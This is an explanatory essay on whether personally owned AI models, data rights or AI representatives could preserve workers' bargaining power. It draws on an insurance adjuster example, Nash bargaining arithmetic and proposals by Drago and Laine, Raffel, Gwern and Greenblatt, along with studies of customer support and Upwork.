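# Can individually owned AI models preserve human economic bargaining power?

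## Ownership, bargaining power and the argument that links them

A personal model is an AI model that carries the knowledge, judgment and style of the person who controls it. Some writers and companies propose that workers own such models, so that firms still have to bargain with them as AI takes over more of their work. The proposal rests on the idea that someone who owns something a firm needs can get better terms because she can refuse to supply it.

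The question is already practical in insurance claims adjusting. Adjusters inspect damage, interview claimants and witnesses, work out whether the policy covers the loss and negotiate the settlement. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, puts their median pay at $78,020 in 2025 and says that beginners handle small claims under an experienced colleague before moving on to larger, more complex ones. An adjuster with twenty years at one company would have her notes, recorded calls and settlement papers stored on its servers. *LLMs for unstructured claims data* (Lieberthal, 2026) lists this kind of material as text that actuaries could mine with language models.

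Much of what makes the adjuster good at her job appears in no manual. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot easily explain. Autor's lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), take the idea from Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Verisk's *The new adjuster reality*, a vendor's article and so more useful as illustration than as evidence, gives the example of knowing how to read a medical narrative. An adjuster who cannot explain such a judgment may still leave traces of it in her files, which show the claims she questioned, what she asked and what she agreed to pay. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) argues more generally that recordings of experienced workers let a firm capture skills that are hard to put into words but visible in practice. Some employers now collect such records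 for this purpose. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers in April 2026 to capture clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens to train AI agents.

### What an employer can build from her files

The insurer would start from a base model, a general AI model that a laboratory has trained on very large amounts of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, here old claims, so that the model's answers become more like those in the dataset.

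In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fairly small open model on about two million vehicle warranty claims. Each claim held three short texts by repair technicians: the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The model was trained to produce the third text from the first two, to speed up adjusters' decisions. On 200 cases that people had checked, graders judged 81.5% of its answers a strong or perfect match with the real repair. A general model of similar size, given only instructions, reached 62.1%, counting only its usable answers. So old records contain knowledge that a small general model lacks. But that knowledge came from a great many technicians, and the model only proposes repairs. It does not interview anyone or settle disputed claims.

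Mo and colleagues left the base model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, which adjusts each large matrix of weights by the product of two thin matrices. With their settings, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix (16.8 million numbers) needs an add-on of about 262,000 numbers, one sixty-fourth of the size. This matters for ownership because a personal model made this way is a small file that does nothing without the much larger base model, which somebody else built and licensed.

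An employer can also use a worker's files without training a model on them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes retrieval, in which an adjuster searches past claims for comparable injuries or causes of damage, and a language model uses the selected documents to write a response. A worker whose only right was to forbid training on her files could not stop her employer from using them this way.

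### Four things people call owning your AI

"Owning your AI" can mean having rights over one's data, controlling the weights of a personal model, owning a share of a model that someone else runs, or subscribing to a service that stores information about the user. These arrangements give the holder very different powers.

| What the person holds | Use | Refuse | Sell | Take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
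| Rights over her data | Consult the records, or train a model on them | Forbid others to train on them | License them | A copy, if the right includes access |
| Control of a personal model's weights | Run the model on any suitable machine | Deny others access | Rent out the model's work, or sell the file | The file, within the terms of the base model's license |
| A share in someone else's model | Nothing beyond what other customers get | Nothing, short of a controlling vote | The share, if the terms allow | Only money |
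| A subscription that remembers her | The service, while she pays | Her own fee and any further data | Usually nothing | At most an export of saved notes and chats |

In a survey, Cullen and colleagues told workers roughly that a data right lets you decide whether your employer may train AI on your data, and that the employer may pay you a price you both accept. Such a right can come too late. If the insurer trained a model last year, a right to refuse from today onward lets the insurer keep using that model, unless the law also orders the insurer to delete it.

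Weights give firmer control because the holder can keep the file on her own hardware, as Mo and colleagues kept theirs inside the organization. But she earns from the model only by letting others see its output, and a customer who collects enough output may be able to train a second model to do the same things, a process called distillation. The customer would then have lasting use of abilities he had paid only to rent.

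Shares and subscriptions provide less of the control that the argument depends on. An adjuster with stock in an AI company may receive dividends from a model trained partly on the files of thousands of colleagues, but she cannot stop an insurer from using it. With a subscription, the provider holds both the weights and the memory. If she leaves, the provider loses one fee and she may lose years of accumulated context, so leaving would probably hurt her more than the provider.

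### How a fallback sets the price

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because refusing would cost the other side something. Economists measure that cost from each party's fallback, which is what the party gets if there is no agreement. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem gives each side its fallback and then divides whatever the agreement adds:

*worker's pay = her fallback + γ × (joint output − her fallback − firm's fallback)*

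Here γ (gamma) is her share of the gain, a number between 0 and 1. Cullen and colleagues build their model of work data on this rule and treat γ as a summary of factors such as regulation and labor market conditions. When γ is one half, the rule gives the pay that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

Suppose the adjuster adds 100 to the insurer's output and both fallbacks are zero. The gain from agreement is 100, and she earns half of it, 50. Now the insurer uses her files to train an AI that yields 60 without her. Output with her in the job is still 100, but the insurer gets 60 even if talks fail, so agreement adds only 40. Her skill has not changed and she still gets half the gain, but that half is now 20, and the insurer keeps 80. If she instead owns that AI and can withdraw it, the insurer's fallback drops to zero and she earns 50 again.

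That result depends heavily on what the insurer can do once she withdraws her model. If it still has the claim files and can build a replacement that yields 50, she earns 25, which is 5 more than she would earn with no claim on the AI at all. The price depends on the insurer's best alternative to her model, regardless of who owns that alternative.

Ownership can also help her by raising her own fallback, which is what she could earn elsewhere. If a rival insurer would pay her 30, she earns 65 when there is no AI. When her employer owns an AI that yields 60, the same outside offer raises her pay from 20 to 35. A model that she can take to a rival might improve such offers, which is a separate benefit from being able to deny it to her present employer. Cullen and colleagues set the worker's fallback at zero, so their analysis omits this effect.

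The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI makes the worker herself more productive. In it, a job produces whichever is larger, the worker's output or the AI's. The two are therefore substitutes, meaning that having one lowers the value of adding the other. The adjuster, for example, was worth 100 to the insurer before the AI and 40 after it. Inputs can also be complements, where having one raises the value of adding the other. If the adjuster and the AI together produced 160, and the AI alone only 30, agreement would add 130 and she would earn half of that, 65, while owning nothing. She would then have much less need of a personal model to defend her pay.

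Which case applies may differ between people in the same trade. US postings for junior insurance adjusters have fallen by close to half since early 2024, while senior postings remain around 80% above their 2017 level, according to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*. That would fit AI replacing beginners' routine work while experienced judgment stays in demand, though according to the article, cost pressures and a general hiring slowdown could also explain the fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think a similar split is possible across the economy, with AI reducing the value of many people's expertise and increasing that of a few.

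### Income and leverage

In the adjuster's example, pay and the power to refuse rise and fall together, but in practice a person can have one without the other. Leverage here means the power to make the other side worse off by refusing.

A later version of the study by Cullen and colleagues gives a small example of people who could earn income from their data but had almost no leverage over the buyer. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 people on a survey platform a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Among those who had just watched a video explaining that such answers can train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who saw a video without that explanation. Participants' right to refuse gave them very little bargaining power, because anyone who held out for $50 would have withheld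 only one record among hundreds. Those who refused gave up $10, while the buyer did not obviously lose anything comparable.

Meta's employees had roughly the reverse. After weeks of protest and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Toohey mentions no payment. The concession was modest, since recording remained the default, but the employees changed the terms as a group without owning the data or any model.

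The difference matters most when a deal comes up for renewal. A buyer who can manage without the seller may cut the payment or end it, and the seller can do little to stop this. If the seller's refusal to deal would hurt the buyer, the seller has some protection for as long as that remains true.

### The argument in five premises

For personal models to preserve bargaining power, and not merely bring in some money, five things have to be true together.

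1. **AI needs knowledge that individuals hold.** In a survey of 1,039 employed Americans by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80% reported knowledge beyond their employer's documentation in areas such as client interaction and data analysis. This establishes that workers believe they hold such knowledge. An AI might do the job well without it, and then a model of the adjuster's judgment has little to withhold.

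2. **A model that the person controls can hold that knowledge.** The warranty model drew on two million claims. One adjuster has far fewer, and some of what she knows may never have reached a file.

3. **The law lets her keep it.** US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data that their work generates, as Cullen and colleagues note, so she may need her employer's permission to train a model on her own cases.

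4. **Refusing costs the buyer something even though other sellers exist.** The example above had a single worker. If a colleague offers the insurer a model that yields 55, the insurer's fallback is 55 and the adjuster earns 22.5, even with full control of her own model. Separate owners can weaken one another in this way without intending to. She might still sell, so a failure here could leave her with income and little leverage.

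5. **This lasts as AI improves.** Suppose that all the other premises hold today and she earns 50. Two years later a new general model, which has never seen her files, handles claims well enough to yield 90. The insurer's fallback is now 90, agreement with her adds 10, and she earns 5, although she still owns everything that she owned before.

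## Who proposes personally owned models, and what they expect of them

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the fullest political argument for personal models. They worry about more than wages. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need those people's work, and that AI able to do the work would remove that reason to invest. They want individuals to control AI built on their own knowledge, so that the powerful still need ordinary people.

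### The comparison with oil states

Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Among its causes, Drago and Laine stress incentives. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work gets something back when it builds schools, while one funded by oil gets its revenue whether or not it builds them. They expect AI to put most governments and large companies in the same position as the oil-funded government, and they think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

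Drago and Laine's examples show that the incentive does not determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel. Omanis therefore had some leverage even though they did not control the oil, because a revolt would have badly hurt the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones. They see two better options. One is Norway's approach, which needs a strong democracy and an honest civil service before the money arrives. The other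 is an economy in which many people still produce something valuable, which personal models are meant to support.

The comparison with oil is weakest on who collects the profits. The owner of an oil field can sell the oil for far more than it costs to extract, but competition might make AI cheap, and then the profits would go to whoever adds something scarce to it. Drago accepts this, and in a podcast interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, he called cheap, widely available AI a necessary but not sufficient condition for escaping the curse. People would still need something scarce to add, and he suggests their knowledge.

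### Two stages, and a time limit

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely, which they call diffusion. In the first stage, AI would make people more productive. Easy fine-tuning would let individuals and small businesses put their local knowledge, judgment and taste into models of their own. An insurance adjuster, for example, might know which repair shops in her town pad their estimates.

The Intelligence Curse predicts that if AI can cheaply do any analysis once it has the inputs, value will move to whoever can physically and legally supply those inputs. The plan therefore calls for people to collect their own data and keep it away from the large AI companies. They may sell it, as long as they don't permanently give up their advantage for a low price. Drago and Laine also want AI itself to be cheap, because a system that could mostly replace a professional for $20,000 a year would be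 a bargain for her employer but might be more than she could afford.

The second stage begins when people can rarely compete with AI at the work. They would then delegate, own things and decide what is worth doing. Each person would have agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) closely fitted to her values. The agents would earn her an income while relying on her judgment, taste and tacit knowledge, and the state would tax her income instead of the agents' activities.

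Neither author thinks that making people more productive is "an infinitely durable fix". They expected people to keep an advantage in vague, context-heavy work for "at least a few years". They based this partly on a trend measured by METR, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. Extrapolating from that trend in April 2025, they estimated that AI was almost seven years away from completing software tasks that take a person a month, at 80% reliability, and almost nine years away from tasks that take a year. They added that new algorithms would very likely shorten these timelines. The first stage is meant to allow time for a political response and for many people to acquire businesses, skills and capital while their work still has value.

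The second stage is harder to believe. If AI has overtaken people at most work, it is not clear why an agent would still need its owner's judgment, or why a customer would prefer that owner's agent to anyone else's. The owner might then have an income from property but no power to refuse. Besides agents, Drago and Laine propose forbidding AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.

They themselves acknowledge that, in the first stage, tools that amplify people may amplify the most talented far more than everyone else. They answer that even if only a small fraction of people stay economically relevant, governments will still have a reason to educate everyone to find those few. That may keep schools open, but it does not help an average adjuster get better terms from her insurer.

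### Workshop Labs and the difficulty of staying independent

Drago and Laine founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build part of this plan, with the stated aim of making people irreplaceable. Drago said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that further progress in AI depends on good data about tacit and local knowledge, which workers already have on their laptops and in their daily routines. The company would take an existing model, tune it heavily to one person's work and lock it so that only that person could use it. He expected people to buy it mainly because it did their work better than an ordinary model, with privacy as an extra, which is roughly how he thinks Apple sells phones.

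The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked about a poorly paid doctoral student in mathematics who is offered hundreds of dollars for each worked proof. Drago replied that the AI companies would not pay everyone on earth a couple of hundred dollars for their data, which he thought was roughly what it would take to win by buying it. This reply is weak because a company that wants to automate mathematics only needs enough mathematicians to sell, even if the rest refuse.

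Workshop Labs tried to constrain itself legally and technically. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a social purpose, in this case increasing people's economic opportunity. It also planned to encrypt customers' data and process it in sealed-off parts of Nvidia chips. Drago wanted customers to be able to check, without having to trust him, that the company could not train a larger model on their data or sell it to their bosses.

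In April 2026 Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The two companies had similar businesses. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets developers customize open models by attaching add-ons to them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel, who has a similar aim, says in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* that he is not sure whether the Workshop Labs team is still working on its original mission. His post is dated June 2025 but was evidently finished after the acquisition.

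Thinking Machines, the new parent company, had about 120 employees in March 2026, up from about 30 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). It has large suppliers of its own. Nvidia invested in it, and the two companies agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Thinking Machines. The Google deal that SiliconANGLE covered was reportedly worth billions of dollars.

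Independent companies may still be able to provide personal models, since this is only one acquisition, and joining a richer firm may have been the founders' best chance of building them. But the acquisition shows that only some promises to customers are secure when a company changes owner. Encryption can stop a new owner from reading a customer's data, but it cannot make that owner keep the service running, hold the price down or go on serving individuals. To protect herself against those changes, the customer needs a copy of the weights that she can run elsewhere and a license to the base model that lets her do so.

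### When an organization is the owner

Thinking Machines set out its philosophy in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, three months after the acquisition. Its argument starts from economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that central planning fails, however clever the planners are, because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people. Thinking Machines adds Polanyi's point that much of this knowledge is tacit. For example, a shopkeeper rearranging her shelves uses know-how that changes with every week's sales and would be of limited use in the shop next door. The company argues that a single AI trained in one place would face the same problem as the planners. It allows for exceptions such as chess and mathematics, where the goal can be stated exactly and nothing relevant is hidden.

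From this it concludes that producing knowledge and applying AI "are not substitutes". That is a much stronger claim than Drago and Laine's "few years", and it has no end date. The main example is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to automated production lines in 2014 so that people would keep learning what to teach the machines. One carmaker's decision from before today's AI existed is weak evidence for a general rule. Thinking Machines also sells the customization that the rule recommends.

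The essay is also less clear than Drago and Laine about who should own the result. The company wants individuals as well as organizations to be able to train their values into a model's weights, because it thinks that prompts change only the surface. But when it discusses economic advantage, it describes organizations as the owners, arguing that customers do best "by organizations owning it and tailoring it to their goals".

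An insurer that owns a model tuned to its adjusters' judgment is better protected against an AI company that sells the same product to all the insurer's rivals. But the adjuster is no better protected against the insurer, and she may be worse off, as in the earlier example where her pay fell from 50 to 20.

By Hayek's argument, she could also have leverage because she can stop working. If her knowledge goes out of date and only someone doing the work can renew it, the insurer needs her to keep working, whoever owns the model. This leverage would last as long as the insurer needed the updates.

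Another proposal would let companies keep the systems but give workers a stake in them. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University's business school, makes it in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work*, written for a series published by the Aspen Institute, a US policy organization. He starts from the fact that copyright protects what a person makes but lets others imitate how they make it. That was a reasonable balance until machines could quickly copy a particular person's way of working. He suggests that lawmakers might require a market giving workers "some capital ownership over systems trained exclusively on their data". For example, a surgeon could let a company train robots on her technique and perhaps retire on the returns.

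Sundararajan thinks AI developers have an interest in this too. If people cannot earn from their skills, they have less reason to acquire them, and developers could then run short of human examples to train AI on. His main doubt is that it may be hard to tell how much one person's data contributed to a system's output, and even harder to write that into a contract. Limiting the right to systems trained *exclusively* on the workers concerned makes this easier, but it leaves out any system that mixes their data with other people's, such as the warranty model. The surgeon's bargaining power is greatest before the recording starts, when she can still refuse. After that she has an income but cannot stop the system from being used, unless her contract lets her withdraw it. Sundararajan does not estimate how long the income would last.

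### One person, one model

Raffel states most directly the hope that personal models will give people leverage. He expects many companies to replace workers with AI even if it is somewhat worse, as long as it is faster and cheaper, with the wages going to the AI's provider instead. Running open models on their own computers would give people more control, but he sees no reason it would save their jobs, since employers could use the same models. So he wants models specific to each user. A "Colin model" would write in his voice and know his tastes, and anyone who wanted to use it would have to work with him.

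Raffel names two conditions for personally owned models: the model must be safe from theft, and companies must keep releasing good open models for people to build on. The second worries him because training these models is expensive and a few rich companies, many of them Chinese, produce the best ones. He would like much more public funding. He worries less about quality, because open models trail the best closed ones by perhaps six months and he expects small ones to be good enough for most work soon.

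That last point also helps the employer, because an insurer could run a small general model without the adjuster. Being the only source of the Colin model gives Raffel leverage over people who specifically need Colin.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen is more ambitious and more pessimistic. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern 2025, revised June 2026) proposes a model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences closely enough to act for her. Under his three principles, the model must amplify its user rather than replace her, must not steer her towards anyone else's goals, and should help her develop as a person. He considers protection against scams and manipulation by other AIs as important as productivity.

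Gwern aims for a hundredfold increase in productivity because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If some share of a job must still pass through a slow step, the speedup for the whole job is at most one divided by that share. A programmer who has to review a tenth of the work can become at most ten times as productive, however many AI agents she runs. Autonomous agents don't have this limit, so her employer gains by removing her. To become a hundred times as productive, she could handle no more than 1% of the work herself. Gwern finishes less than one good essay a month, so a hundredfold increase would mean up to three a day, with about 160 minutes to check each.

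He thinks even this would only let people hope "to keep up for a while". In his argument, people would be protected by being productive, not by their power to withhold a model. The system would also be expensive at first. He tells designers to aim for one costing more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, or at least $12,000 a year, about 15% of the median adjuster's pay. He would begin with chief executives and researchers and expects prices to fall.

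Gwern and Raffel disagree about where the model should run. Gwern calls local models a dangerous temptation, because most people do not want to run servers and cannot secure them against skilled attackers. He prefers encrypted, tamper-proof machines in a data center, run by a startup whose founders keep voting control. His users would get strong privacy but would depend on one company to stay in business and stick to its purpose, much as Workshop Labs' customers would have.

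### Representation in place of expertise

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shares some of Drago and Laine's goals but rejects much of their economics. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post he wrote in about an hour and a half, he doubts that local data is important or that fine-tuning gives local people much of an advantage. He also sees little point in a campaign to make people more productive with AI, because companies already have huge incentives to do that and the effort might speed up AI without lengthening the period in which people are needed.

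He would rather give everyone an AI representative that advises them and acts for them. It could invest their savings as skillfully as a rich person's adviser would, or warn them that a company's shareholders were losing control of it. The representative would help people use the power they already have through their money and votes, and it would not need to know anything about their trades.

Greenblatt would make such representatives trustworthy by requiring AI companies to let outsiders fine-tune their models. The companies would either offer the necessary tools themselves, under inspection, or give their weights to secure third parties that would offer the tools. Other firms could then compete to produce versions loyal to their users. He compares this to telecoms rules that separate a network's owner from the firms that sell services over it. Users would have a right of access but would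 not hold the base model themselves.

Commenters on the post identified a weakness in this plan. One asked how a representative could help a low-skilled worker whom robots had completely outclassed, since she would have nothing to bargain with. Another pointed out that a government might run tens of thousands of stronger models against her single model. Good advice seems likely to help most those people who already have savings, shares or a vote that counts, and a worker whose only asset was her labor would get much less from it.

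Laine replied in the same thread. He welcomed the access rule and said that fitting AI to individual users was already part of his and Drago's plan. The main disagreement was over how much anyone can change the direction of the technology. Laine attributed about half of the industry's race towards autonomous agents to culture and choice, which would leave room to build tools that need people. Another commenter answered that a person working with AI is almost always worth much less than an AI that can really replace the person. If that is right, the first stage of diffusion ends as soon as AI can replace people, and any campaign for better tools would be working against market incentives.

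### The risk of misuse

Personal models require many people to have access to capable base models, and some of those people will be dangerous. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Raffel considers this the greater worry about open models, since they run without the filters companies put on their own services, and free tools make it easy to train the safeguards away. The access that would let an adjuster teach a model her judgment would also let someone else train it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

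Drago and Laine take the danger seriously, partly because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to put AI under the control of a few people, the outcome they most want to avoid. In The Intelligence Curse, they propose making the world harder to attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Raffel doubts that anyone can make open models fully robust and would settle for making misuse too expensive to be worthwhile. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Drago pointed to early research by Kyle O'Brien in which models trained on data stripped of biological material somewhat resisted later attempts to put it back. Docker asked what would happen with the next danger, and the one after that. Drago conceded that people's safety would depend on how fast they could build defenses.

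That proposal risks a lot on defenses that mostly do not exist yet, although he is right that control by a few has its own dangers. Greenblatt proposes a compromise in which companies or approved third parties would keep the most capable weights. A narrow set of safeguards would block help with biological weapons and similar harms, and rules would stop the companies from using their terms of service to control customers in other ways. This looks safer than publishing all the weights, but it weakens ownership. The adjuster could shape a very good model but not take it with her, and her bargaining power would depend on a regulator's willingness to keep her access open.

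## Whether AI still needs knowledge that only individual people hold

The argument for personal models assumes that AI needs something only individual people know. Its supporters often rely on Hayek and Polanyi, as Thinking Machines did. But the two made different claims, and AI threatens Polanyi's more directly.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. He objected that no board could gather all the scattered information. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a freight journey will otherwise run half empty, or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. Such facts would often be out of date by the time they reached a planner, so Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge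 should make the decisions. He thought that almost everyone has some unique information that is useful only if that person gets to act on it.

Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words. An adjuster who could not state the rule she followed used to be safe from automation, because a programmer needed the rule to write the program. Machine learning doesn't need it, since a model can infer a pattern from the examples in her old files. A model can therefore learn her skill even if Polanyi is right that she cannot explain it.

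AI undermines less of Hayek's claim. A model can take in far more information than a planning board could, including know-how that nobody could have written in a report. But training it on past insurance claims doesn't give it the information that a roof came off this morning. A person or a sensor has to detect the damage and report it. Hayek's argument also doesn't establish whether people with unique information get paid well for it. For example, a shop assistant may earn only the going wage even when nobody else knows that the freezer is making a strange noise.

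### When a café manager's knowledge can leave the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn Hayek's argument into a model of who should own what. They use Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's property rights theory of the firm, which starts from the observation that contracts cannot cover everything. A café chain cannot specify in a contract exactly how hard a manager must work at learning her neighborhood's tastes, so she will work at it only as much as she expects to benefit. Her benefit depends partly on her fallback if she and the chain cannot agree, and that fallback depends on what she owns.

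The model has a headquarters and two café managers. Each café has a physical asset (the premises and ovens) and an information asset (the manager's local knowledge), and the ovens are worth nothing to anyone who lacks the knowledge. The parties agree on who owns the assets, then each invests effort in the business, and finally they divide what they have produced. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join.

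Suppose first that the knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the business then produces more value overall if she also owns the ovens. Their proof reaches Hayek's conclusion through incentives. If she owns the ovens, anything she learns about local tastes would raise her income even if talks with headquarters failed, so she has more reason to learn. Headquarters has just as much reason to invest as before, because it could not have used the ovens without her anyway.

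Now suppose AI turns her knowledge into data or a model that headquarters can own. The best arrangement then depends on two quantities. Lambda (λ) is the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Alpha (α) is the share of that value, before any gain from coordination, that she could obtain without headquarters. In the equations for her incentives, central ownership contributes λ/6, while owning her café contributes 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

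*λ > 1 + 3α*

If she could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to multiply that value by more than 1.6 for central ownership to be the better choice, but any gain would be enough if she could obtain none of it. Central ownership may be better even below this threshold, because it gives headquarters more reason to invest.

Headquarters may own all the knowledge and still be unable to use it, since there is a limit to how much anyone can process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this by letting headquarters coordinate only K of its N sites. If the managers are alike, the condition becomes

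*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI raises this capacity, K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once and search much larger collections. So AI favors central control both by making local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters use more of it.

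Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early examples come from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to direct when each store mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples fit the prediction, but most predate today's AI, and large retailers had other advantages, such as negotiating directly with manufacturers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

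Their model also implies a risk of personal models that they do not discuss. While a worker's knowledge is only in her head, she has some leverage without needing a contract or a court. Once she puts it in a file, other people can copy the file, and she needs security and legal protection to keep that leverage. Making the file may still make sense if her employer would otherwise build a similar model from her records.

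#### What would still favor local control

Some knowledge may resist this process. People still read faces and voices well, and they often handle rare cases better than models, which have few examples of them to learn from. Customers' more unusual preferences are also hard to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink, but they assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, so their conclusion doesn't cover the years before such AI exists. They also think local decisions may do better during the transition when conditions are changing fast.

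Other limits would remain even with highly capable AI. Signals take several minutes to travel to Mars and back, so some decisions have to be made there, but a machine can make them. The law may help people more directly by requiring a licensed pilot or physician, and the public may want a human judge. A personal model is not much use for keeping those jobs, because the law or the public demands a person.

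In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could also move power away from headquarters. He points out that in a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at the head office, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and customer analysis that only a large chain could once afford, so she might not need the chain. Goldfarb adds that AI is spreading quickly and that platforms such as Shopify already coordinate many small sellers without making their business decisions.

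Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outward in this way, but think the gains from coordination would usually still favor the center. Neither side estimates λ or α for a real industry, so the disagreement remains open. Goldfarb's argument, even if right, gives only limited support to the premise about scarce personal knowledge. An adjuster who could use AI to start her own business would have a better fallback, which would give her bargaining power. But that power would come from skills AI had supplied, which her competitors could also get.

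### What the best customer service agents got

The clearest evidence that AI can spread tacit skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a large business software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now very old. It followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

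Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Among less skilled and less experienced agents, the increase was 30%. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six months. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

This pattern alone doesn't show that the assistant was passing on what good agents did, because weak performers may simply have more room to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have three other findings that suggest it was. The agents who followed its suggestions most closely gained the most. Low-skill agents wrote more like high-skill ones after the assistant arrived. And when software failures interrupted the suggestions, agents who had been using them still did better than they had before the tool, so they had apparently learned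 something. The researchers call the evidence on writing suggestive, which seems right. None of these tests traces a particular practice from one expert to one novice, but together they make it fairly convincing that the assistant spread good agents' practices.

The best agents' own productivity barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so the study cannot show whether the company paid its top agents more or less once the tool had spread their methods. It does show why their bargaining position might weaken. Suppose a veteran's work is worth 100 and a novice's 60, so the company would pay up to 40 extra for the veteran. If AI raises the novice's output by 30%, to 78, and does nothing for the veteran, the company would pay at most 22 extra.

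The company may still need its best people to solve new problems. Top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly worsened their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if experts stop contributing original answers, later versions of the AI will be worse at new problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can disrupt the way top agents work. An expert who keeps finding good answers to new problems could therefore stay valuable after the company has learned everything in her old chats. But she would be bargaining over her future work, which a model of her past work would not contain.

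### What clients on Upwork now pay for

If AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, buyers should become less willing to pay for strong ones. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) looks for this effect on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. It follows 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, to March 2026.

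Siddiq and Zhang divided each worker's profile into four blocks. Three give clients information about the worker's human capital, meaning her skills and experience: how she presents herself; her education, past jobs and portfolio; and her record on Upwork, including ratings and client comments. The fourth is her hourly rate. They converted the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and used these to predict how many contracts each worker would win in each quarter. To measure how much a block mattered, they fitted the model with each of the 16 possible combinations of blocks and averaged how much adding that block changed the prediction.

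They then compared lines of work by their exposure to AI. The exposure score is the share of tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less, at the same quality. It was 0.02 for photography, 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation, which was among the highest.

After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of the three human capital blocks to predicted demand fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to work with no exposure, while price's contribution rose by 1.1%. Over the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

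Most of the 7.8% reflects the overall fall in demand, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. Contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed work. The contributions of the four blocks must add up to predicted demand, so when demand for translators drops, some of those contributions must drop too. The increase in the importance of price is more informative, because everything else fell.

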